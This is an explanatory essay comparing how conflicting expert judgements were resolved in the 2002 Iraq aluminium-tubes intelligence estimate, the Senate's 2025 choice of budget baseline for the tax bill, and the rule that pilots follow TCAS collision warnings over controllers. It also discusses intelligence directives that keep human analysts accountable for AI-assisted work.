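The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, supported the CIA, judging it "highly unlikely" that Iraq intended the tubes for rocket motors. Its analysts thought the walls too thick and the specifications too strict. According to the WMD Commission, they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. The analysts said they had not received the department's report. According to Levi, they had instead compared the tubes with two American rockets.

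Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications to check, but the agency refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The CIA commissioned tests of whether the tubes could survive spinning at rotor speeds. In January 2003 its contractors reported results suggesting that the tubes were too weak. After the CIA questioned their method, they issued a correction, which the agency took as proof that the tubes were strong enough. The Energy Department rejected that interpretation. Levi reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the CIA's centrifuge expert why the department had been left out of one analysis. The expert replied that the CIA was paying and was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

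### How the agencies voted

Albright describes the procedure as a vote in which roughly ten agencies had one vote each. The WMD Commission, which describes a coordination meeting, gives these positions:

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Security Agency | Yes | Yes |
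| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No | No |

The National Security Agency intercepts communications, and the geospatial agency analyses images. Neither specialises in centrifuges, but their two votes on the tubes cancelled out those of the Energy and State departments.

The Energy Department agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, even though it rejected the majority's main evidence. It relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, its efforts to keep nuclear staff together and reports, later found to rest on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. The commission called this position flawed. The department's own analyst denied any political pressure but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war"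 and deny that Iraq was rebuilding. More agencies therefore agreed that the programme was under way than agreed about the tubes, although they agreed less about the reasons. White House officials later defended themselves by pointing out that even the Energy Department had largely agreed that the programme was under way, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004).

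### How the dissents disappeared

The classified Estimate recorded both dissents on the tubes, and the State Department's doubts about the nuclear programme also appeared in a summary for the president. About a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA released a public version. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two texts. Where agencies had disagreed, the public version used "most analysts assess" or "most analysts believe", without naming the departments that had dissented. It gave a reason for the disagreement only once. Its editors also removed "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings, which turned judgements into statements of fact, and cut a box showing how confident the agencies were.

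The wording had changed from "most agencies" to "most analysts", although nobody had counted the analysts. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that "most US experts" thought the tubes were for centrifuges. According to Albright, nearly all the centrifuge experts who had studied the case thought they were not. Powell mentioned that other experts disagreed, but he grouped them with "the Iraqis themselves". A month later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had returned to Iraq, told the council that it had found no evidence of any use for the tubes except rockets.

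The White House released parts of the classified text in July 2003, after the invasion. The CIA released another version in June 2004, in response to a request from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

### What the inquiries found

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets, according to the summary in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004). The committee also found that the CIA had wrongly claimed that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge, had reported some test results misleadingly and had at times paid too little attention to other agencies' dissents. It criticised the failure to explain the uncertainties in the Estimate. John McLaughlin, then acting head of the CIA, conceded that the opening summary lacked qualifications but argued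 that anyone who read the whole document would find plenty to debate.

The WMD Commission, chaired by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It treated the purpose of the tubes as a largely technical question and said the agencies knew the relevant facts or could have found them. It criticised the agencies most harshly for failing to recognise the rocket. It considered the majority's view that the tubes suited centrifuges more defensible, though still wrong.

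After the war, American investigators found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes made at home while still trying to buy precise ones abroad, which fitted the rocket explanation poorly. They attributed this largely to bureaucracy and fear, because engineers under a demanding chief had tightened specifications, hoping to fix inaccurate rockets. The investigators found no programme to build a centrifuge from the tubes.

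Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts to change their views of Iraq's weapons, but the Senate committee's leaders disagreed about how important that was. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* quotes the committee's senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, describing an "environment of intense pressure" created by officials who had already announced their conclusions. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had said on television on 8 September 2002 that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear programmes. The agencies agreed the Estimate weeks later, so they knew which answer the White House preferred.

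### Counting votes, trusting experts or reporting both answers

Giving each agency one vote produces an answer on time and prevents the CIA from imposing its own. It can also make errors less likely. If five agencies each have a 70 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, a majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if four of them copy the fifth, the figure remains 70 per cent. The same problem can arise when several AI systems share errors. If the agencies judge independently but each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority's chance falls to about 32 per cent.

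The agencies' judgements about the tubes were not independent. The CIA became more confident because of the Army's mistake, and most analysts shared the assumption that Iraq wanted a bomb. A president who receives only the majority view can't tell whether four agencies have checked a claim or one has checked it and the other three have agreed. Peter Zimmerman, a scientific adviser to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, similarly objected that majority votes make poor science.

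Giving more weight to experts would have helped on centrifuges, where the Energy Department was right. Some outside specialists complained to Albright that agencies with no knowledge of centrifuges had far outnumbered those with it. But the dispute required expertise in both centrifuges and rockets. The government's nuclear experts thought the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges, and its rocket experts thought them poorly suited to rockets, so deferring to both would have left the president without a plausible explanation.

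Each side could claim centrifuge experts. The CIA's leading analyst on the tubes had worked in the American centrifuge programme at Oak Ridge, although on a different type of machine. The agency brought in a "red team" of Oak Ridge experts to test its theory, according to a passage quoted by the National Review. Intelligence agencies had few past judgements they could check, unlike hurricane forecasters, who can earn trust through thousands of checked forecasts. According to one person who received classified briefings, the CIA discounted the Energy Department's view because it believed the department had underestimated Iraq before 1991. The CIA had also missed much of Iraq's programme at that time.

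If the agencies report both answers, the decision-maker learns of the dispute and can consider which mistake would be worse. The WMD Commission favoured stronger competition between agencies for a similar reason, that it exposes policymakers to independent views. On Iraq, it found the dissents at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority. But a busy politician then has to settle a question about wall thickness or choose an adviser to trust. According to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, administration officials said they had relied on repeated assurances from George Tenet, the CIA's director, that the tubes were for centrifuges. Reporting both answers also makes it easier to avoid blame, because officials can cite the agency they followed and the agency can cite the dissents it printed.

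The best procedure for a dispute like this would have been a technical review, with both answers going to the president if the reviewers still disagreed. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee was suited to the task, having advised CIA directors on nuclear questions for decades, but Albright reports, citing an official, that it never evaluated the tubes. A review would have taken time, and the agencies prepared the Estimate in a hurry, but they had been arguing about the tubes for more than a year. A committee that compared the two sides' measurements would probably have noticed that the tubes matched Iraq's rocket. That finding might not have changed the decision to go to war, since senior officials had taken public positions before the Estimate existed.

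### Directive 203: uncertainty, alternatives and dissent

In 2004 Congress responded to the failures over Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001 by requiring common standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, now sets out these standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Several of them address mistakes the agencies made over the tubes.

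Analysts have to express likelihood in terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. They must not combine likelihood and confidence in one sentence, because confidence describes the quality of the basis for a judgement. The 2002 Estimate expressed "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its programme but gave no probability. Analysts should also assess plausible alternative explanations and identify what evidence would make them more or less likely.

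Under the directive, significant differences between agencies "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who use the intelligence. The classified Estimate arguably did this already. The directive has no separate rule for public versions, which is where the dissents were left out.

The ombuds, an independent senior official within ODNI, hears analysts' concerns about bias, political influence and poor methods. Analysts from other agencies normally have to try their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds can counsel, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but the directive does not authorize the ombuds to decide which agency's answer the government should adopt.

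### Directive 505: who answers for AI

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), Gerald McMahon, a government intelligence analyst, considered how analysts could meet these standards when using generative AI. He argued that a suitable tool would have to cite its sources, separate facts from assumptions and give reasons for favouring one explanation over another. He wanted Directive 203 amended to make clear that the human analyst is responsible for the analysis.

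ODNI put that principle in a separate directive in January 2025. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI that the intelligence agencies develop, buy or use, although it largely exempts free public tools that they use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. ODNI later amended it to reflect executive orders that ended federal diversity programmes. The amended text divides responsibility as follows:

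| Who | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Appoints a chief AI officer for all the agencies |
| Chief AI officer | Answers for carrying out the directive, sets common guidance and a risk framework, designates a registry of AI models, and chairs a council of the agencies' AI officers |
| Head of each agency | Appoints the agency's AI officer, has systems tested and audited, and sets up a process for approving uses and another for identifying who is accountable for unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased outputs |
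| Each agency's AI officer | Oversees the agency's AI from adoption to retirement |
| Chief data officer | Sets minimum standards for documenting training data |
| Chief information officer | Works with the chief AI officer so that the agencies' shared computer systems can support AI |
| ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer | Helps prepare guidance on privacy and bias, and reports to the director at least once a year |
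| Staff who use AI | Remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on it |

Staff must also be able to challenge, reject or replace an AI system's findings "when appropriate". Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

The directive contains no rule for conflicting AI outputs. It gives the chief AI officer the task of "deconflicting" agencies' decisions only when they concern whether a system might reveal classified data. Suppose the CIA and the Energy Department each used an AI system to analyse an order for tubes, and the systems gave different answers. Each agency would have a process for dealing with an inaccurate output, but the directive does not say who should work out which output was inaccurate. If the agencies' analysts then published different judgements, Directive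 203 would call for them to tell their customers about the difference. If two systems inside one agency gave different answers, the analyst should discuss any plausible alternative, but neither directive specifically requires her to disclose that a second AI system had supported it.

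## The cost of the 2025 US tax law: a Senate chairman replaces the official baseline

In the last weekend of June 2025, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gave the US Senate two estimates of the cost of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years when measured against the CBO's own baseline, but would reduce them by $507.6 billion against the baseline chosen by Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). The Senate used Graham's baseline to decide whether the bill complied with Senate rules.

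The same office produced both cost figures for the tax bill, using the same estimates of what the tax cuts were worth. The two parties disagreed about what to compare the bill with and whether an elected chairman could decide that himself, whereas the agencies that argued over Iraq's aluminium tubes disagreed about a fact.

### The rules the bill had to meet

CBO is a nonpartisan agency that estimates for Congress what bills would cost. For taxes, it has to use figures from the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

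Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation is a fast-track procedure that lets a simple majority pass budget legislation (WXXI News, *Senate Republicans start debate on ICE funding package*, 2026). Congress first adopts a budget resolution, which sets how much committees may change spending, revenue or the deficit.

The Byrd rule lets any senator object to parts of a reconciliation bill that do not belong in it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out six tests, two of which depended on the baseline in 2025. Senators can strike a committee's tax cuts and spending increases if its part of the bill breaks the limit in the budget resolution, or if that part would add to the deficit in any year after the period the bill covers.

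The parliamentarian, the Senate's expert on its own procedure, advises on these objections, but the presiding senator rules on them. Waiving the rule or overturning the ruling takes 60 votes.

Republicans had passed their 2017 tax cuts through reconciliation too. As the Congressional Research Service explains, they made the cuts in individual income tax rates temporary because they had not found enough savings to offset the long-run cost. Those cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025, and Republicans now wanted to make them permanent.

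### One tax cut measured against two baselines

For a bill's effect on deficits, the comparison with a baseline is:

recorded cost = deficits with the bill − deficits in the baseline

Suppose a tax cut worth $100 billion a year expires after the first year of a ten-year period. Without any tax cut, deficits over the ten years would total $5,000 billion. Congress is considering a bill to extend the cut for the other nine years.

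A current-law baseline includes one year of lost revenue because it assumes that the tax cut expires on schedule, while a current-policy baseline assumes that the cut continues and includes the loss for all ten years.

| Baseline | Deficits in the baseline | Deficits with the extension | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | $5,100 billion | $6,000 billion | $900 billion |
| Current policy | $6,000 billion | $6,000 billion | $0 |

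The government borrows the same amount in both rows. But if the budget resolution let the committee add no more than $500 billion to deficits, the extension would exceed the limit in the first row and stay within it in the second.

Congress can record the full cost under either convention if it uses the same one for both bills. Under current law, it records $100 billion when it enacts the one-year cut and $900 billion when it extends the cut. Under current policy, it would treat the new cut as lasting from the start, recording $1,000 billion at once and nothing later. If Congress uses current law for the first bill and current policy for the second, it records only $100 billion, and the other $900 billion never appears as the cost of any bill. Congress did nearly this with the individual tax cuts of 2017, first recording them as temporary and then extending them as though they had always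 been permanent.

### How Graham's baseline prevailed

In April 2025, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to adopt a budget resolution that gave Graham authority to adjust the baseline for current tax policy. According to Roll Call's *‘Current policy’ debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts*, the adjustment removed $3.7 trillion in lost revenue on paper, and the Senate Finance Committee could then add up to $1.5 trillion more. The same resolution gave the House's tax committee a limit of $4.5 trillion, measured in the usual way against current law.

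Graham relied on section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. It provides that, when enforcing budget limits, Congress determines spending and revenue "on the basis of estimates made by the Committee on the Budget" of the chamber concerned. "Determining the baseline is my job, not anybody else's," he said that April.

On Saturday 28 June, Democrats asked for a meeting with Republicans and the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, to discuss whether the rules allowed the new baseline. Graham declined, so the two sides could not argue the point in front of her. His spokeswoman said there was "nothing to debate", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate spars over Trump agenda budget tactic as Democrats cry ‘hypocrisy’* (2025). Graham later told the Senate that MacDonough had said the baseline was up to him.

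The next day the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, formally objected that his own party's bill would add to deficits after 2034. He raised the objection so that it would be rejected. According to the Congressional Record (2025), the presiding officer, Republican senator Bernie Moreno, ruled that he had to rely on the Budget Committee's determinations and would find no violation unless the committee, "speaking through its chairman", asserted one.

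Democrats then asked him four questions. He confirmed that the Senate had never enforced these limits on a reconciliation bill using any baseline except current law. He also confirmed that the Finance Committee's part of the bill used current policy for taxes but current law for health programmes such as Medicaid, and that the other nine parts used only current law.

On Monday the Senate upheld the ruling 53 to 47. Every Republican voted for it, including Rand Paul and Thom Tillis, who had opposed taking up the bill. Thune then raised an objection under the $1.5 trillion limit, and Bill Hagerty, now presiding, rejected it for the same reason. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, appealed and lost by the same margin, as The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies* reported.

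The presiding officer's rulings mattered more than the votes, because overturning a ruling takes 60 votes. Republicans could have kept the rulings in their favor with as few as 41. If the presiding officer had accepted the objections, Republicans would have needed 60 votes to save their tax cuts, unless they were willing to break with Senate procedure. Trump signed the bill on 4 July.

### CBO's two sets of figures

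CBO published an estimate against each baseline. For Graham's baseline, it took its January projections and added the Joint Committee staff's estimates of the effects of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 tax law (Congressional Budget Office, 2025). Merkley asked for figures on only the Finance Committee's part of the bill, and CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, supplied them in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (Congressional Budget Office, 2025).

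| | CBO's own baseline | Graham's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bill, 2025–34 | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Saves $507.6 billion |
| Finance Committee's part, 2025–34 | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Saves about $0.3 trillion |
| Finance Committee's part, after 2034 | Adds to deficits | Does not add to deficits |

Under CBO's baseline, the Finance Committee's part exceeded its $1.5 trillion limit by about $2 trillion and failed the long-run test, but it passed both tests under Graham's baseline. Swagel had written to Graham that this part would add "not more than $1.5 trillion", according to The Hill's *CBO says tax piece of GOP megabill could violate Senate Byrd Rule*. That statement confirmed only that the committee had stayed within its limit, though readers could easily have mistaken it for a cost estimate.

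Even on Graham's baseline, the bill adds about $492 billion to deficits from 2025 to 2029 before saving about $1 trillion from 2030 to 2034, because the new tax cuts cost the most in the early years and the spending cuts grow over time. Some of those tax cuts, including the deductions for tips and overtime, expire at the end of 2028. If a later Congress extends them using a current-policy baseline, the extension will also appear to cost nothing.

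These totals leave out interest on the extra debt. In *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, said the Senate bill would add over $3.9 trillion with interest. For the law as enacted, CBO estimated $3.4 trillion without interest, according to the American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO’s Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

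### The case for the chairman

Graham's defenders said he was using a power Congress had given him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Parliamentarians Advise, Senators Decide* (2025) argued that the parliamentarian has no power to "rule" on anything, and that the Senate's budget rules leave the scoring of proposals to the budget committees. A majority of senators had also approved the resolution that let Graham adjust the baseline. On this view, Democrats were asking an unelected adviser to overrule senators.

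Republicans could also quote Democrats. In 2022 the Budget Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published a guide to the budget process, which stated that the committee's chairman "makes the call on questions of numbers". Thune said the guide showed that the chairman did not have to use official estimates from CBO or the Joint Committee. The phrase is good evidence that Democrats accepted the chairman's authority over numbers. It supports Graham less if choosing a baseline is a question of what the rules mean, because interpreting the rules is the parliamentarian's job.

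Graham and Thune cited other precedents in the Congressional Record (2025) for 30 June. In 2008 the Democratic chairman, Kent Conrad, changed the baseline for a farm bill. In 2012 the Obama administration described an extension of expiring tax cuts as a saving by comparing it with current policy. But the farm bill was not a reconciliation bill, and CBO and the Joint Committee had scored the 2012 extension against current law and estimated that it would cost nearly $4 trillion.

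The closest precedent concerned Head Start, an early-education programme. In their budget resolution for 2022, Democrats required CBO to assume that Head Start's funding would continue, so that a reconciliation bill creating a new childcare programme would look cheaper. Roll Call reports that this saved about $19 billion on paper, and that the House passed the provision but the Senate never took it up. Graham's change was nearly 200 times as large. Still, Democrats had tried to change a baseline to fit a bill within its limits, so they could not object in 2025 on principle alone.

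The current-policy baseline also has a good argument in its favour, regardless of who chose it. After the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, both parties expected to extend most of them, so projections that assumed they would expire made future deficits look too small. Both the Bush and Obama administrations used adjusted baselines for this reason. The law governing CBO's baseline also treats spending and taxes unevenly, because CBO must assume that many large spending programmes continue past their expiry dates but that most temporary tax cuts end. Mike Crapo, chairman of the Finance Committee, complained that under a current-law baseline Congress appears to cause a deficit merely by declining to raise people's taxes.

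### The case against

Critics mainly object that a limit does not restrain a majority that can choose how to measure compliance. In the worked example, senators who want the extension will choose the second row whenever the first would block them. The Byrd rule exists partly to protect the minority, since setting it aside takes 60 votes, but after the ruling the majority party's chairman decides whether the minority has a valid objection about the numbers.

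Maya MacGuineas, president of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, asked where it would end if a chairman could make up whatever numbers he wanted. In *Senate Should Not Undermine Budget Rules to Pass Tax Cuts*, she warned that a future majority could use the same method for student debt cancellation or Medicare for All (universal public health insurance). The current-policy baseline leaves out only the cost of continuing existing policy, so a majority would first have to enact Medicare for All, perhaps for a year or two, and could then extend it at no recorded cost. Her group calculated that the new baseline could allow up to $33 trillion of extra borrowing, before interest, in the two decades after the first ten years.

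Some Republicans were uneasy too. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana voted for the budget resolution but said on the floor that the change might be within the rules without being wise. Jodey Arrington, the chairman of the House Budget Committee, objected that the Senate's plan set a dangerous precedent because it lacked enforceable savings to offset the tax cuts.

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, called the manoeuvre the "nuclear option", the Senate's term for overriding its rules by a simple majority, according to The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling*. That goes too far as a claim about the written rules. The 1985 budget law sets out how CBO must construct its baseline, and the Senate had always used that baseline in reconciliation. VerBruggen, a critic at the conservative Manhattan Institute, concludes in *A Better Byrd Rule* (2025) that Republicans broke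 with this standard practice but violated no written rule, because the Byrd rule does not specify a baseline.

Elected members have a good claim to choose the convention, because research cannot settle whether a temporary tax cut should be counted as continuing. Graham also defended his choice in public, so voters know whom to hold responsible. The weakness in his position is that he applied current policy only to taxes, and only after Congress had benefited from recording the 2017 cuts as temporary. A majority that preferred current policy could fairly adopt it for both taxes and spending, and count new temporary measures as permanent from the day it enacted them. Under that rule, the recorded cost of the 2017 cuts would have been far higher.

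VerBruggen proposes a law requiring a current-law baseline and capping the budget period at ten years. This would turn the norm into a written rule and prevent a chairman from choosing a baseline after he knows which one his bill needs. A future majority could still repeal the law or have the Senate reinterpret it.

### Choosing a baseline and making an estimate

A baseline is a convention, but an estimate of how much revenue a tax cut would lose is a prediction that can be wrong. In 2025 Graham replaced the baseline but kept CBO's and the Joint Committee's estimates, so a reader could convert one total into the other by adding or subtracting about $3.8 trillion.

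Moreno's ruling has no such restriction. Suppose a later chairman claims that a tax cut worth $100 billion a year will cost only $20 billion because the economy will grow faster. CBO might find no evidence for this, but the presiding officer would still have to rely on the chairman's estimate. Section 312 fits this case better than Graham's because it refers to "estimates" and never mentions a baseline. A chairman's legal power may therefore be strongest over revenue predictions, where an elected official has the least claim to it because being elected does not make someone better at forecasting.

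Republicans also disagreed with CBO on factual questions. They maintained that the bill would pay for itself through growth, and Thune told the Senate that it could raise national output by as much as 4.9 per cent. He also said that CBO had underestimated federal revenue after the 2017 tax cuts by $1.5 trillion. Comparing projected with actual revenue is a fair test of the forecast, but even a comparison as thorough as the National Hurricane Center's checks of its own forecasts could not show whether the tax cuts produced the extra revenue, because inflation and other economic changes also affected it.

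### Do independent fiscal bodies reduce optimism?

Governments that make their own forecasts tend to be too optimistic. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), by the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel, compares official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic by about 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. The bias was worse in the eurozone, whose members had to keep their deficits under a common limit. A government that expected to break the limit could forecast a deficit below it instead of cutting spending.

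Chile was an exception. After reforms that began in 2000, panels of independent experts estimated the long-run growth and copper prices on which its budget target depended, and its official forecasts were not too optimistic on average. In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), Frankel and Jesse Schreger also found less bias in eurozone countries where an independent institution provided budget forecasts.

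Both studies compare countries that chose their own institutions, so some of the difference may be because governments that already wanted honest forecasts were more willing to create an independent body. But the eurozone result supports the critics' main objection, since officials under a deficit limit skewed the numbers the limit depended on. That is a reason to leave estimates to CBO, but it has less bearing on who should choose the baseline. CBO's independence did not prevent Graham from choosing one, though it could still publish the other figure beside his.

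### The 2026 reconciliation bills

Republicans used reconciliation again in 2026, but there is no sign that they used Graham's baseline. The second bill provided about $70 billion, mainly for immigration enforcement, and the Senate passed it in early June, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate GOP cool to House push for third party-line budget bill* (2026). The budget resolution for the bill openly allowed two Senate committees to add up to $70 billion each to deficits. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026) lists the resolution's procedural provisions. One lets the budget levels change when CBO updates its baseline, and none adjusts the baseline for current tax policy. The bill had no large expiring tax cuts to extend, so a current-policy baseline for taxes would have been of little use, and its absence doesn't mean that Republicans had given up the power to set the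 baseline.

Graham was also planning a third bill, but he died in July 2026. Townhall's *Reconciliation 3.0 Is Set to Keep Chugging Forward* (2026) reported that Ron Johnson of Wisconsin was set to succeed him as chairman, and described the bill as mainly $350 billion for defence. In August, Senate Republicans put off the bill's budget resolution until the autumn, according to Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026). Any chairman, including a Democrat, can still use the 2025 rulings as precedents.

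## Aircraft collision warnings: the rule that the machine prevails over the controller

Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. If an air traffic controller gives a conflicting instruction, international rules now require pilots to follow TCAS. This is one of the strongest cases in government for giving a machine final authority. Regulators made the rule explicit after two aircraft collided in 2002, killing 71 people. One crew had followed the controller, and the other had followed TCAS.

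### How TCAS works

TCAS doesn't depend on the controller's radar or on the aircraft's own navigation equipment. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, describes how it detects a conflict. TCAS sends out a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically. The delay before a reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply itself contains the other aircraft's altitude. Once a second, TCAS estimates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest. In simplified form:

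time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

If the aircraft are on course to pass too close vertically, TCAS reacts in two stages. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before they would pass, and pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS never instructs pilots to turn, and it doesn't fly the aircraft. The pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

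### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed almost at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. Skyguide, a Swiss company, controlled that airspace from Zurich.

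Only one controller was in the Zurich control room. His colleague had gone to rest about 20 minutes earlier, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was moving between two workstations because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen airport on a separate radio frequency. He had no visual warning of conflicts because technicians were modifying the computer system. He tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen, but the backup telephone system had failed.

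Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an automatic warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but couldn't get through. They did not contact the aircraft themselves because the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller there.

The BFU reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, radio recordings and TCAS data.

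| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the crew begins to descend | Is finishing the instruction |
| 34 | The pilot begins to descend | | |
| 33 | | Copilot: "It says: climb." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." | |
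| 30 | | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 29 | | The crew acknowledges the repeated instruction | Repeats the instruction, then reports the Boeing on the wrong side |
| 27 | | The pilot pushes forward again | |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | | |
| 13 | The crew reports "TCAS descent" | | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

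The copilot who pointed out the TCAS instruction was an extra pilot with no official role on the flight. The instructor beside the pilot was in command. The pilot seems to have hesitated, but the controller then repeated his instruction because the crew had not acknowledged it the first time.

The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the controller, or if both had followed TCAS. The controller had not told the Boeing to change altitude, and if it had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, taking five seconds to react and about three to reach the required speed, each aircraft would have moved roughly 740 feet in opposite directions. They would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart, or somewhat less if TCAS had told them to level off early. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation,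 simulated the encounter and also found that the first TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

TCAS was also at fault. It could reverse an instruction, but it kept directing the Boeing down towards an aircraft that was also descending. EUROCONTROL found that a software change developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal. The aircraft would then have passed safely if the Boeing's pilots had responded.

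### The guidance in force that night

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, had published several texts on TCAS. The manufacturer and regulators had added their own.

| Source | Guidance to pilots |
|---|---|
| ICAO's rules of the air | Take the action that will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on TCAS |
| ICAO's flight procedures | TCAS assists pilots, who keep "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict |
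| ICAO's technical standards | Avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction |
| Manufacturer's pilot guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but follow its instruction if the two conflict, except when using emergency authority |
| Tupolev flight manual | Looking out and carrying out controllers' instructions correctly are the most important protections; TCAS is an additional instrument |
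| European regulators' training leaflet | Follow TCAS if it conflicts with the controller |

The leaflet dealt directly with the conflict the Tupolev's crew faced, but it was guidance for European operators. The crew's own manual gave them good reason to obey the controller. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes of the accident.

ICAO also told controllers not to change an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The controller in Zurich could not apply this rule because he did not know about the manoeuvre. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 21 seconds after starting it, and he did not hear them. TCAS equipment could send its instructions to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function.

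Regulators had already seen the danger of such a conflict in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided. Both were descending, one on a controller's instruction and the other on an instruction from TCAS. About 100 people were injured.

### The rule since the accident

ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. *Resolution advisories* (2025), guidance from the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, also requires pilots to obey at once. According to OPSGROUP, which publishes safety information for flight crews, ICAO makes an exception when obeying would put the aircraft in greater danger, such as hitting terrain or stalling. Even then, the pilot should not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because the other crew may be relying on the coordinated instruction.

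The controller's duties have changed less. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must stop trying to alter that aircraft's path but should pass on information about other traffic. Once the aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. Under the 2002 wording, that responsibility returned when the controller acknowledged that the crew had resumed its previous clearance, or when the crew accepted a new one. TCAS therefore has priority only briefly. A controller who hasn't yet heard the pilot's report may still give a contrary instruction, so pilots need a rule that works even when the controller doesn't know about the advisory.

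### Why machine priority works here

Pilots have no time to weigh the reasons behind two conflicting instructions. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds, and the standard response requires pilots to begin the manoeuvre within five. TCAS data was also more current than the controller's, because the system recalculated every second while his radar picture updated every 12 seconds.

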